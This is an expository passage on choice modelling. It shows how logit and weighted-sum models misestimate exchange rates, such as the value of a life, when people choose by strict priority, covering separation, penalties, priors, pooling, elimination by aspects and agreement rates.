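Real people slip, and slips can give the estimates a finite size. Suppose that the record contains only two kinds of pair, each repeated many times: one life against \$10 million, and equal lives with a difference of \$1 million. Let $p_c$ be the share of the conflict pairs in which the official picks the life, and $p_t$ the share of the ties in which she picks the larger saving. The model has two weights and two shares to match, so it can match both exactly. The lead in each kind of pair has to equal the logarithm of the odds:

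$$w_1 - 10w_2 = \ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}, \qquad w_2 = \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = 10 + \frac{\ln[p_c/(1-p_c)]}{\ln[p_t/(1-p_t)]}.$$

If she makes the wrong choice 5% of the time on both kinds of pair, the weights are 32.4 and 2.9 and the rate is again \$11 million. If she gets 98% of the conflict pairs right but only 80% of the ties, the rate rises to \$12.8 million. If we swap those percentages, it falls to \$10.4 million. Her priorities are the same in each case, so the differences come entirely from how often she errs on each kind of pair.

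The extreme case is an official who never errs when lives are at stake but is sometimes careless about money. Her mistakes when options tie on lives keep the weight on money finite, but nothing limits the weight on lives, so the exchange rate goes to infinity. This is quasi-complete separation. Lu and Saito call the result a lexicographic-logit model, in which a strict priority decides first and a logit breaks the ties. They prove that a logit can approximate exactly the models of this kind, including the ordinary logit as the special case in which everything ties at the first stage. The analyst therefore recovers the official's true priority when she is sometimes careless about money, but not when she makes no mistakes at all.

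The logit curve also fits her poorly in a fuller record with random errors. Suppose she faces each of the 31 kinds of pair from the small record many times and makes the wrong choice 5% of the time in each. The logit model can't reproduce a constant error rate, because it makes errors rarer as the lead grows. The best-fitting weights are about 3.8 per life and 0.24 per \$1 million, a rate of about \$15.5 million per life. With these weights, the model gives her a 79% chance of choosing one life over \$10 million and a 56% chance of choosing an extra \$1 million when lives are equal, although she actually makes each of these choices 95% of the time.

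A few errors do not always produce overlap. If only one pair in the record offers a single life against \$10 million, and she takes the money by mistake, her choices match those of an adder who values a life between \$9 million and \$10 million. The data are still separated, and the maximum-margin weights are 19 and 2, which put a life at \$9.5 million.

### Penalties

Analysts who want finite estimates even when the chooser makes no mistakes often add a penalty for large weights. A common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number that sets the penalty's strength. Giesen and colleagues describe a market research method that combines such a penalty with the margin requirements above. The method lets the fit miss some of those requirements but penalizes the misses.

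An extremely weak penalty on a logit model makes little difference to the exchange rate. Soudry and colleagues cite a result by Rosset and others that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction. They add that a penalty of fixed size generally leads to a different direction. The table gives the estimates for the small, error-free record of 31 pairs, using a penalty of half the strength times the sum of squared weights.

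| Strength of penalty | Weight on a life | Weight on \$1 million | Exchange rate | Predicted chance of choosing one life over \$10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Very large | Very large | \$11 million | Close to 100% |
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.185 | \$13.3 million | 65% |
| 10 | 0.717 | 0.104 | \$6.9 million | 42% |
| Very large | Close to zero | Close to zero | \$0.38 million | Just under 50% |

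A penalty at first raises the exchange rate between lives and money, even though it falls most heavily on the larger weight. Cutting the weight on money by 0.1 allows the weight on a life to fall by 1 without reducing the life's lead over \$10 million. A mild penalty therefore shrinks the money weight by a larger proportion than the life weight.

When the penalty is stronger, it outweighs the gain in fit from getting the hardest pairs right, and the rate falls. At a strength of 10, the model still gets 27 of the 31 choices right. It misses the four pairs that set one life against \$7 million, \$8 million, \$9 million or \$10 million. These pairs best distinguish a strict priority from a modest exchange rate, but an analyst who looked only at the overall accuracy of 87% might attribute the misses to noise.

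The units also begin to affect the result. Under a very strong penalty, the weights are proportional to the total leads of 21 lives and \$55 million, as they are after the first step of gradient descent. If the analyst records money in billions instead of millions, the second total becomes 0.055 and the fitted value of a life rises from \$380,000 to \$382 billion. Yes/no attributes avoid this problem. If the record contains each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight schemes once, the total leads are 16, 8 and 4, so the weights stay in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1 even under a very strong penalty.

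Kessels and colleagues recommend a different penalty, devised by the statistician David Firth. It multiplies the likelihood by a measure of how informative the choices are about the weights. This measure approaches 0 as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, which rules out infinite estimates. In the record with only two kinds of pair, Firth's penalty has the same effect as adding half a correct choice and half a mistake to each kind. If the official makes 20 perfect choices of each kind, the weights are 40.9 and 3.7 and the rate is \$11 million. The rate now depends on how often the analyst asked each question, even though every answer was correct. With 5 conflict pairs and 50 ties it is \$10.5 million, and with 50 conflict pairs and 5 ties it is \$11.9 million.

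### Priors

In Bayesian terms, a penalty is a prior, which describes which weights were plausible before anyone saw the choices. Rainey (2016), in the *Technical Appendix for "Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models"*, proves that for very large values of the separated weight, the posterior distribution is proportional to the prior. The choices can rule out small weights but provide almost no evidence about whether a large weight is 50 or 5,000, so under separation the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

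Firth's penalty corresponds to a standard default prior, Jeffreys' prior. *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017) finds that Jeffreys' prior often adds too much information, giving smaller estimates than even highly sceptical priors would. *Separation and rare events* reports that in large political datasets where both the outcome and the explanatory variable are rare, Jeffreys' prior can even reverse the direction of the estimated effect. In the paper's simulations, priors centred at zero that allow for large values avoided this reversal.

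In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) studied which simple rules a weighted model turns into as its prior is strengthened to the limit. Their question is similar to the one here, but they used linear regression instead of a logit and studied guesses about facts instead of preferences.

The first model assumes that the analyst knows the direction of each attribute's effect. Each weight has a bell-shaped prior centred at zero, with the wrong-signed half cut off. As the prior narrows, all the weights shrink towards zero and the data have less influence on their relative sizes. In the limit, the average weight is the same for every attribute. The model is then equivalent to tallying, a rule that counts how many attributes favour each option.

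Tallying correctly predicts the official's choice in 21 of the 28 pairs of yes/no schemes. It ties in six others, all of them conflict pairs, and is wrong in one, where a scheme that only fixes an accident spot is paired with one that has everything else. A prior strong enough to erase her priorities completely would therefore still reproduce three-quarters of her choices.

Their second model can become a strict priority rule. Ordinary regression adjusts each weight for the overlap between attributes, and this model's prior suppresses those adjustments. In the limit, each attribute's weight depends only on its validity, which is the share of pairs it predicts correctly among those where the two options differ on it. In the official's 28 pairs, the validities are 100% for fixing an accident spot, 75% for being within budget and 62.5% for finishing this year, and the corresponding weights are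 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

The model then needs a rule for turning weights into a choice. If the rule uses only the attribute with the strongest signal, the model becomes Take The Best, the strict-priority rule for guesses. If the rule counts signals instead, the same prior gives tallying again. The strict priority therefore comes partly from the decision rule that Parpart and colleagues added, and an extreme prior on an ordinary weighted sum would not have produced it alone.

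Parpart and colleagues tested both models on 20 datasets that psychologists had used to compare simple rules with regression, on subjects such as house prices and mammals' sleep. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and predicted the rest. Take The Best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 datasets when the training samples were small, but a prior of intermediate strength did better than either extreme in nearly every case. This suggests that the simple rules did well because they resemble a sensible prior, and that throwing information away does not itself help.

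## What happens when people with different priorities are pooled

Surveys seldom collect enough choices from each person to estimate that person's weights or priorities. Jedidi and Kohli call this the main difficulty with choice data, so they pool people into groups. Many analysts fit one set of weights to everybody. If the people in the pool have strict priorities but rank them differently, their combined choices can look like those of one person who makes smooth trade-offs.

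### An 80 to 20 split

Suppose 100 officials in a transport department compare schemes that either fix a known accident spot or don't, and that save either \$1 million or nothing. Eighty officials put fixing the accident spot first and use money to break ties. The other twenty do the reverse, and nobody makes mistakes.

When two schemes differ on only one attribute, all 100 officials choose the better scheme. In a conflict pair, where one scheme fixes the spot and the other saves the \$1 million, they split 80 to 20. If $a$ is the weight on fixing the spot and $b$ is the weight on \$1 million, a single logit matches that split when

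$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}} = 0.8, \quad \text{so} \quad a - b = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

As under separation, the unanimous choices make both weights grow without limit, but the gap between them must stay at 1.39. Their ratio, $1 + 1.39/b$, therefore approaches 1 as $b$ grows.

The fitted exchange rate therefore approaches \$1 million per accident spot. This matches no official's priorities, because eighty of them would not give up a spot for any sum and the other twenty would give one up for any sum, however small.

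If the department considers schemes that save \$2 million, eighty officials would still fix the accident spot. But in the model, the spot's lead is $a - 2b = 1.39 - b$, which falls without limit as the weights grow.

| Weight on \$1 million | Weight on the spot | Predicted share choosing an extra \$1 million when spots tie | Predicted share choosing the spot over \$1 million | Predicted share choosing the spot over \$2 million |
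|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.39 | 95% | 80% | 17% |
| 5 | 6.39 | 99.3% | 80% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 11.39 | 99.995% | 80% | 0.02% |
| Actual choices | | 100% | 80% | 80% |

As the model fits the record better, it does worse on \$2 million. The size of the majority doesn't affect the exchange rate's limit either. With a 99 to 1 split, the gap between the weights would be 4.6 instead of 1.39, but the exchange rate would still approach \$1 million. If all 100 officials put the spot first, the maximum-margin rate would be \$2 million, so a single dissenter is enough to halve the rate.

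If people sometimes make mistakes, the fitted weights stay finite, but the prediction is still wrong. Suppose each official makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, and the record contains equal numbers of conflict pairs, pairs that differ only on the spot and pairs that differ only on money. The best-fitting weights are about 3.6 for the spot and 2.5 for money. The model predicts that 19% will choose the spot over \$2 million, but 77% would.

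### A smooth curve from people who never trade

A record with more amounts of money makes the illusion more convincing. Suppose the officials face the 31 kinds of pair from the small record of lives and money, again without mistakes, and 80% put lives first while 20% put money first. Every conflict pair splits 80 to 20, whether \$1 million or \$10 million is at stake. The best-fitting logit has weights of about 4.2 per life and 0.42 per \$1 million, or roughly \$9.8 million a life. It predicts that 98% will choose one life over \$1 million, 88% over \$5 million, and 48% over \$10 million.

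This looks like a sensible population that becomes more willing to give up a life as the amount of money rises. The average prediction over the ten conflict pairs is also right, at 80%, so checking the overall share would not reveal the problem. An analyst has to plot the actual shares against the amount of money to see that they don't change.

Real surveys suggest that people who always favour one attribute can strongly affect a pooled estimate. In *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) reanalysed a Danish survey in which 2,197 drivers chose between car journeys that differed only in time and cost. About 16% always chose the cheaper journey and 6% always chose the faster one. A single logit model fitted to all the drivers gave an estimated value of 37.9 kroner for an hour. Excluding the drivers who always chose the cheaper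 journey raised this estimate by 48%, while excluding only those who always chose the faster one lowered it by 25%.

These drivers may not have had strict priorities. Someone who always takes the cheaper journey may simply value time at less than the lowest rate on offer, so the choices give an upper limit on that person's exchange rate but no lower limit. A single logit still includes these people in one average value of time.

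With three attributes, the majority preferences in a pool can even form a cycle. Suppose each of three schemes has one advantage: it fixes an accident spot, is within budget, or will be finished this year. A third of the officials rank these attributes spot, budget, date, a third rank them budget, date, spot, and a third rank them date, spot, budget. Two-thirds then prefer the spot scheme to the budget scheme, two-thirds prefer the budget scheme to the date scheme, and two-thirds prefer the date scheme to the spot scheme. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. No single set of weights can reproduce all three majorities, so a logit fits best when it gives every scheme the same score and predicts an even split between each pair.

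If everyone in a pool chooses without error from their own fixed ranking, adding an option can never increase another option's share. An analyst who finds such an increase can therefore rule out a pool of error-free strict-priority choosers. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with two people who choose partly at random, in which one option's combined share rises from 45% to 55% after a third option becomes available.

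### Giving each person their own weights

The usual remedy is a mixed logit, also called a random-coefficients logit. Each person has their own weights, drawn from a distribution that the analyst estimates, and an option's predicted share is the average of everyone's logit probabilities for it.

The weighted-sum model fits these choices if each group of officials has its own weights. In the first example, suppose the eighty officials have weights of 20 for the accident spot and 10 for \$1 million, and the other twenty have the reverse. The model then predicts an 80 to 20 split in the conflict pairs and near unanimity in the rest. It can also reproduce the circular majorities, with a separate set of weights for each third of the officials.

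But each group's exchange rate still has the same problem as a single consistent chooser's. With weights of 20 and 10, the model splits the eighty officials evenly between the accident spot and \$2 million, so the predicted share for the spot falls from 80% to 40%, and at \$3 million it is close to zero. Weights of 100 and 10 would fit the record almost as well and would keep the predicted share at 80% up to \$9 million. The choice between these weights depends largely on the shape of the distribution the analyst assumes.

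*Allowing for heterogeneous decision rules in discrete choice models* (Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly, 2011) shows how much pooling people with different priorities can matter. It uses data from the 1,676 drivers in the Danish survey who answered all eight usable questions. Hess and colleagues first fitted a mixed logit that treated people who always chose the cheaper or faster journey as having extreme tastes, with weights drawn from a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail. They then added two groups with strict rules, one that always chose the cheaper journey and one that always chose the faster.

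| | Mixed logit | Mixed logit with two strict groups |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −7,360.6 | −7,350.3 |
| Mean value of an hour, in kroner | 89.0 | 70.7 |
| Standard deviation of that value | 267.8 | 125.9 |

The values in the last column are for the drivers outside the strict groups. The fit improved by only 10 units, against 1,565 from moving from a single logit to a mixed one. Yet the mean value of time fell by a fifth and its spread by more than half. A few people who might have had no exchange rate had been raising and widening the estimated distribution for everyone. Hess and colleagues caution that a different distribution would have given different shares. They also doubt that an analyst could ever tell whether someone who always picks the cheapest option has a strict priority or just hasn't seen a good enough offer.

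### Rankings that no mix of weights can produce

*MixDPO* (2026), which uses mixed logit to train language models, cites a result by Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily well under mild conditions. A random utility model is, in effect, any population in which each person has some ranking of the options.

Chang, Narita and Saito (2026) explain in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* that McFadden and Train's result requires letting the analyst add squares, products and higher powers of the attributes without limit. Many applied studies use a linear mixed logit, which includes only the attributes themselves. That model can fail to approximate choice data whatever distribution of weights the analyst chooses.

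Suppose a shop sells three tablets: 32 GB for \$149, 64 GB for \$199 and 128 GB for \$299. A shopper whose first priority is a price of at most \$199, and whose second is as much storage as possible, ranks the 64 GB tablet first, the 32 GB tablet second and the 128 GB tablet last. Every extra 32 GB costs \$50, so a weighted sum of price and storage either rises, falls or stays level from the smallest tablet to the largest, and the middle tablet can never score higher than both others. Even if every customer ranked the tablets as this shopper does, a linear mixed logit could give the middle one at most 35% of sales.

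For a linear mixed logit to approximate every possible population, the number of attributes must be at least the number of options minus one. There must also be no coincidental alignment among the options, like the tablets falling on a straight line. Real markets often fail the first condition because they have dozens of products and only a few recorded attributes.

Chang and colleagues measured how poorly weighted-sum models fit such choices, using four DVDs described by price and number of helpful reviews. Their error score compares true and predicted choice shares across every possible subset of the four, and cannot exceed 1.41. On a single pair, a model that predicts an even split when everyone chooses the same option scores 0.71. No weighted sum could produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. The best linear mixed logit had errors of 0.39 to 0.69 on those 12 and no error on the others.

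An analyst can also add a constant to each option's utility for its unmeasured qualities, but errors still ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 when half the population had one of the impossible rankings and half had its reverse. Adding squares and products of the two attributes removed the error in every case.

On a finite list of options, a weighted sum can reproduce any strict priority over the listed attributes, so a linear mixed logit can match any mixture of people who choose this way. It can fail when people give priority to something the analyst has not entered as an attribute, such as the \$199 limit. Adding a yes/no attribute for that limit would fix the tablet example.

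### Drawing the priorities at random

In Amos Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, the randomness is in the order in which the chooser considers aspects. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The chooser then picks another aspect that only some of the remaining options have, and continues until one option is left.

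Kohli and Jedidi (2015) proved in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* that elimination by aspects is equivalent to choosing by strict priority with a random priority order. At the start of each choice, every aspect gets a score equal to the logarithm of its weight plus a random term with an extreme value distribution. The person ranks the aspects by these scores and applies the strict-priority rule. The random terms affect only the order of the aspects, whereas an ordinary logit adds the same kind of random term to each option.

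If the accident spot has a weight of 4 and the \$1 million saving has a weight of 1, the spot comes first with probability 4/5, so the model predicts the 80 to 20 split in conflict pairs. When only one aspect differs, that aspect always decides. The model therefore reproduces the department's choices exactly with finite weights. The logarithms of the two weights differ by 1.39, the same gap as in the single logit. In Tversky's model, however, this gap measures how often safety takes priority and implies no exchange rate.

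The prediction for \$2 million depends on how the analyst defines the aspects. If money is a single attribute on which more is better, 80% still choose the accident spot. If "saves at least \$1 million" and "saves at least \$2 million" are separate aspects with a weight of 1 each, the share drops to 4/6, or 67%.

Kohli and Jedidi illustrate the model with an example from Debreu. A shopper chooses among a recording of a Debussy suite and two equally good recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. If the two composers have equal weights and the differences between the Beethoven recordings hardly matter, elimination by aspects gives the Debussy a 50% chance of being chosen and each Beethoven recording 25%. An ordinary logit gives each recording a one-third chance, because it keeps the odds between any two options the same regardless of what else is available.

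The model is still related to weighted sums, because each priority order corresponds to its own set of noncompensatory weights. Four aspects have 24 possible orders, so the population is a mixture of 24 types of additive chooser.

Tversky thought of each person's order as changing from one occasion to the next. In the department, each official's order is fixed, but the orders differ between officials. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated choices from each person, because both can produce the same shares when each person chooses once. If each of the 100 officials faced eight conflict pairs, 80 would choose the accident spot every time with fixed orders, compared with about 17 if everyone drew a new order for each pair.

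Hess, Stathopoulos and Daly looked for elimination by aspects among 996 British rail travellers, who each made eight choices among three tickets. They assumed that each person kept the same order across all eight choices, and estimated what share of travellers used elimination and what share used a weighted sum. In the version closest to strict priority, each step kept only the best remaining tickets on the chosen attribute. The estimated share using elimination was 29% when the model gave everyone else the same weights, but 12% when it let their weights vary. With three other ways of turning fares and travel times into aspects, the share was 7% to 9% under common weights and zero under mixed logit, which lets weights vary. The estimated share of people with strict priorities therefore depends heavily on how much the model lets other people's weights vary.

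## Why the fit to observed choices is usually good

Depending on the fitting procedure and the recorded choices, an analyst can conclude that the official values a life at \$380,000, at \$11 million or above any sum of money. Yet models with very different exchange rates often reproduce nearly all the same choices, because a strict priority and any reasonable weighted sum usually rank the same option higher in most of the recorded pairs.

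### Pairs without a conflict

Suppose one road scheme saves 3 lives and \$9 million, and another saves 2 lives and \$2 million. The official approves the first because it saves one more life. An additive chooser approves it too, whether a life counts for 12 points or half a point. The first scheme dominates the second, meaning it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Anyone who gives every attribute a positive weight, or who ranks the attributes by strict priority in any order, chooses the dominant option. An analyst can't tell from such a pair which rule a person follows, but the correct prediction still counts toward the model's measured fit.

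Dominance is common with yes/no attributes because options often tie on some of them. *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2003) examines the 28 possible pairs of eight options with three such attributes and finds that one option dominates the other in 19 of them. In eight of the other nine pairs, any positive weights in the right order of importance lead to the same choice as strict priority. The exception is the pair where one scheme only fixes an accident spot and the other has both remaining attributes. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 are compensatory, since 3 and 2 together exceed 4, but they still reproduce 27 of the official's 28 choices, or 96%.

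The eight pairs are cases of what Şimşek calls cumulative dominance. Her example compares two piles of coins. The first has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the second has 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, so the first does not dominate it. But if we count coins from the most valuable down, the first pile has more coins at every stage, by 6 to 3, 10 to 8 and 12 to 9. Its extra dollars more than make up for the missing fifty-cent coin, and we can see this from the order of the coins' values alone.

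Hogarth and Karelaia propose judging any model of such choices against a baseline that picks the dominant option if there is one and otherwise tosses a coin. On the official's 28 pairs, the baseline would be right on the 19 with a dominant option and, on average, on half of the other nine, or 84% overall. A model that gets 90% right on a record like this beats the baseline by only six points. Hogarth and Karelaia also ran simulations that used simple rules to guess the better of two options. When they added noise, Take The Best and similar rules did little better than the baseline.

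Dominance alone cannot explain a good fit when there are many attributes. If attributes vary continuously and independently, one option dominates the other in half of pairs when there are two attributes, a quarter when there are three, and one in 512 when there are ten.

### Rules that rise with every attribute

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave a more general explanation in 1974. They argued that a weighted sum closely approximates many other rules, especially when a higher value on each attribute always counts in an option's favour, whatever the values of the other attributes. Dawes calls such a relationship conditionally monotone in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

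The official's rule meets both requirements. Saving an extra life improves a scheme's rank whatever happens to money. Saving an extra million dollars improves its rank against schemes that save the same number of lives, and never lowers it. A weighted sum with positive weights also favors more lives and more money, so it can disagree with the official's rule only when one scheme saves more lives and the other saves more money.

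Dawes and Corrigan say that random error makes the approximation even better. Louviere and Meyer explain how this can happen with a shopper who accepts a product only if it passes a cut-off on each attribute. If the cut-offs shift a little between occasions, the chance that the shopper accepts a product rises gradually with each attribute instead of jumping from 0 to 1. A model can fit this gradual rise much more easily than a jump, although it may need extra terms for combinations of attributes.

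Even badly chosen weights can predict well. Dawes describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students, using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. Weights estimated by regression gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings in cross-validation. Equal weights did better, at 0.48. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

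Louviere and Meyer built an example in which a weighted-sum model fits well even though the customers follow a different kind of rule. They invented 15 customers who each said yes or no to 16 pizzas according to a fixed rule, such as accepting any pizza with a low price and a thin crust. They fitted one logit to all 240 answers, with a weight for each of the four attributes. The predicted shares of customers saying yes explained 73% of the variation in the actual shares, and the weights looked sensible. But an analyst who checked only the overall fit would have missed that the model's errors varied systematically with the attributes, even after Louviere and Meyer added a term for every pair of attributes.

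### How often the two rules agree

We can calculate exactly how often a weighted sum agrees with a strict priority in a simple case. Suppose two road schemes can differ by up to 5 expected lives and up to \$10 million. We rescale both differences to run from −1 to 1 and call them $d_1$ for lives and $d_2$ for money. We assume they are independent and that all values in this range are equally likely.

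Let $r$ be the exchange rate in these rescaled units, so that the additive chooser compares schemes by

$$r\,d_1 + d_2.$$

If this chooser values a life at \$20 million, the full range of lives is worth \$100 million. That is ten times the full range of money, so $r = 10$.

The official looks only at the sign of $d_1$, because exact ties almost never happen with continuous attributes. She and the additive chooser can disagree only in a conflict pair, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ have opposite signs. This happens half the time. Within a conflict pair, they disagree if the advantage in money is large enough to outweigh the advantage in lives:

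$$|d_2| > r\,|d_1|, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad |d_1| < \frac{|d_2|}{r}.$$

For a given $|d_2|$ and an $r$ of at least 1, the chance of this is $|d_2|/r$, because $|d_1|$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value of $|d_2|$ is one half, so the two choosers disagree in $1/(2r)$ of conflict pairs and $1/(4r)$ of all pairs. Therefore

$$\text{agreement on all pairs} = 1 - \frac{1}{4r}, \qquad \text{agreement on conflict pairs} = 1 - \frac{1}{2r}.$$

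| $r$ | Value of a life in the example | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement on conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$2 million | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | \$4 million | 87.5% | 75% |
| 5 | \$10 million | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | \$20 million | 97.5% | 95% |
| 25 | \$50 million | 99% | 98% |

In the first row, the additive chooser predicts the official's choice in a conflict pair no better than a coin toss, but still matches her in three-quarters of all pairs. With $r = 10$, we would expect only five mismatches in 200 pairs. An official who slipped 5% of the time would make ten slips in the same number of pairs, so an analyst could easily take the mismatches for slips.

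With $r = 10$, the mismatches are also limited to pairs of schemes that differ by less than half an expected life, and most of them involve large sums of money. If lives came only in whole numbers, none of these pairs would exist and the agreement would be perfect, as the condition on steps and ranges implies. $r$ depends on the ranges as well as the weights, so the same \$20 million per life gives a lower $r$ when sums of money can be larger.

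Assuming that all differences are equally likely slightly favors the weighted sum. If all amounts are equally likely instead, small differences are more common than large ones, and agreement at $r = 10$ falls from 97.5% to about 96.8%.

Adding more attributes reduces agreement less than we might expect. Suppose there are nine lower-priority attributes instead of one, each with a weight of 1, and the top attribute has a weight of 10. Together, the lower attributes could shift the score by as much as 9 points. But usually some favour one option and some the other, so the average shift is about 1.4 points. Under the same assumptions as before, the weighted sum and the strict priority still agree on about 93% of pairs, even though dominance is extremely rare.

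### Agreement in real datasets

Real attributes are neither independent nor uniformly distributed, so measurements are useful. Şimşek also checked how often the most heavily weighted attribute that differed between two objects pointed to the same object as the whole fitted sum across her 51 datasets. She did this with the original numbers and again after reducing every attribute to yes or no.

| Average share of pairs | Original numbers | Yes/no versions |
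|---|---|---|
| One object dominates the other, or the weighted terms are all equal | 25% | 51% |
| The same for cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| The first attribute that differs gives the same answer as the weighted sum | 83% | 93% |

The last row is high even though few of the fitted models had noncompensatory weights, because the data often contain few or no pairs for which a model without such weights would predict the wrong choice.

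Some of this agreement comes from dominance. The averages imply that the two rules agreed on about 77% of the pairs outside the first row in the original data and 86% in the yes/no versions. Agreement also varied a lot between datasets. In the worst one with original numbers, the rules agreed on only 49% of pairs.

Şimşek took the order of the attributes from the fitted weights, so her figures measure how often a weighted sum agrees with the strict-priority rule closest to it. An analyst who gets the official's order wrong could find much less agreement. Her models also predicted outcomes rather than preferences, so the figures do not measure how often real people follow either rule.

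### When good options are bad at something

The share of conflict pairs depends on how the attributes are correlated. Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2005), in *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, call a set of options "friendly" if the attributes are positively correlated, so that options that are good on one attribute tend to be good on the others. In an "unfriendly" set the attributes are negatively correlated, so a buyer has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another.

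Removing dominated options makes a set unfriendly. If a shop stops selling every tablet that costs more than another and is no better, the remaining tablets trade price against quality. Every pair is then a conflict pair, and a model no longer gets any easy ones. If a share $c$ of pairs are conflict pairs, and the sizes of the differences follow the same pattern as before, the formula becomes

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{c}{2r}.$$

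With $r = 2$, agreement is 95% when one pair in five is a conflict pair, 87.5% when half are, and 75% when all are. An analyst could make the same model look better or worse by changing which pairs people see.

Correlation can also change the sizes of the differences, which partly preserves the weighted sum's fit. The next table is based on the assumption that differences in lives and money are normally distributed, with equal spread after rescaling.

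| Correlation between the differences | Share of conflict pairs | Agreement at $r = 1$ | Agreement at $r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 83% | 97.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 96.8% |
| −0.5 | 67% | 67% | 97.1% |
| −0.9 | 86% | 57% | 98.5% |

With equal weights, agreement falls steadily as conflict pairs become more common. With $r = 10$, it barely changes and is highest in the last row. A skewed weighted sum gets a pair wrong when one scheme saves much more money but only slightly fewer lives. Such pairs become rare under a strong negative correlation, because a scheme that saves much more money usually also saves many fewer lives.

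*Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2004) compares how often two rules identify the better option. One rule uses only the single best attribute, and the other gives all attributes equal weight. The single-attribute rule does relatively well when the attributes are positively correlated or when the best attribute is much more informative than the rest.

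Fasolo and colleagues simulated buyers choosing among 21 products with six attributes to measure how much value they lose by ignoring some attributes. A buyer who looked only at the most important attribute still got a product within 10% of the highest possible value, provided that the attributes did not conflict or were unequal in importance. Value was a weighted sum of the attributes, so a strict-priority buyer can do nearly as well as an additive buyer by this measure, even if the two pick different products.

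The general success of weighted sums has a known exception. Louviere and Meyer cite Johnson, Meyer and Ghose (1989) and Dawes and Corrigan for the claim that a linear model will mimic many noncompensatory rules unless the attributes are as negatively correlated as possible, in which case no option dominates any other. For a strict priority between two attributes, the table suggests that the problem is serious mainly when the weights are close to equal. Cut-off rules are harder to imitate. For example, the shopper with a \$199 limit chose a middle tablet that no weighted sum ranks first.

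### More options to choose from

Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, asked people to choose apartments from sets of different sizes. They fitted logit models to the choices and analysed what people said as they decided. They expected people to process information differently in sets of different sizes, which would change the estimated weights and make the model less accurate. The use of attributes and the weights changed as expected, but predictive accuracy did not drop.

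Changing the weights in a weighted sum can partly compensate for a change in how people choose. The road example shows how this might work, although the official's rule there stays the same. Suppose she chooses the best of several schemes instead of the better of two, and that all amounts of lives and money are equally likely.

| Number of schemes | Exchange rate $r$ | Agreement with strict priority |
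|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 97% |
| 10 | 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 100 | 97% |

When there are many schemes, the one that saves the most lives often leads by a small margin, and a close rival may save much more money. A weighted-sum model with a fixed exchange rate between lives and money therefore predicts the official's choice correctly less often. But an analyst who refits the model to choices among 20 schemes can get a much higher exchange rate and restore the accuracy. An analyst who compared only the accuracy of the two fitted models would miss the change, and one who compared the weights might wrongly conclude that the official had come to care more about lives.

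### When small differences do not count

A weighted sum fits choices less well when people follow Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, a softer rule than strict priority, under which they ignore differences below some threshold. In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) tested a logit model and three that were more flexible on simulated choices that followed this rule.

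In the simulation, each option's attributes were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the attributes were ranked in a random order. The simulated chooser went down the ranking until it reached an attribute on which the two options differed by more than 0.2, then picked the option that did better on it. If no difference was large enough, it chose at random. With four attributes, the top-ranked attribute decides 64% of pairs, the second 23% and the third 8%.

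The first flexible model was a generalized additive model, which still adds up a contribution from each attribute, but that contribution can follow a curve. The second was a neural network that processes both options the same way before comparing them. The third was a Gaussian process, which predicts a choice from its similarity to earlier ones.

Cao and colleagues scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which combines the probability a model gives to the choices with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every option a 50% chance would score about 2,100 on 1,500 test pairs.

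The neural network had the best average score, 389.9, in the experiment with 300 training pairs and 2 to 15 attributes. The generalized additive model was best, at 514.2, in the experiment with 10 to 100 training pairs and four attributes. The logit was best in neither, but its score improved by 68% as the training set grew from 10 to 100 pairs, compared with 54% for the generalized additive model and 73% for the neural network. Going from 2 to 15 attributes worsened the logit's score by 65% and the neural network's by 92%.

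An additive model performed best in the second experiment, even though the chooser never added anything up. Allowing curves was enough for it to beat the logit and the two models that could represent interactions between attributes. With so few training pairs, the extra flexibility of those two models may have hurt more than it helped.

A straight weighted sum falls short here, as a two-attribute version shows. Suppose the official considers lives first but lets money decide whenever the rescaled difference in lives is below 0.2, which is one expected life in the example. If the differences are independent and uniform, as in the agreement formula, the best exchange rate is about $r = 3.5$, which matches her choices in 96% of pairs. Raising $r$ to 10 lowers the agreement to 92.5%, because lives then decide too many of the pairs that she decides on money. If she followed a true strict priority,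 raising $r$ would always improve the agreement.

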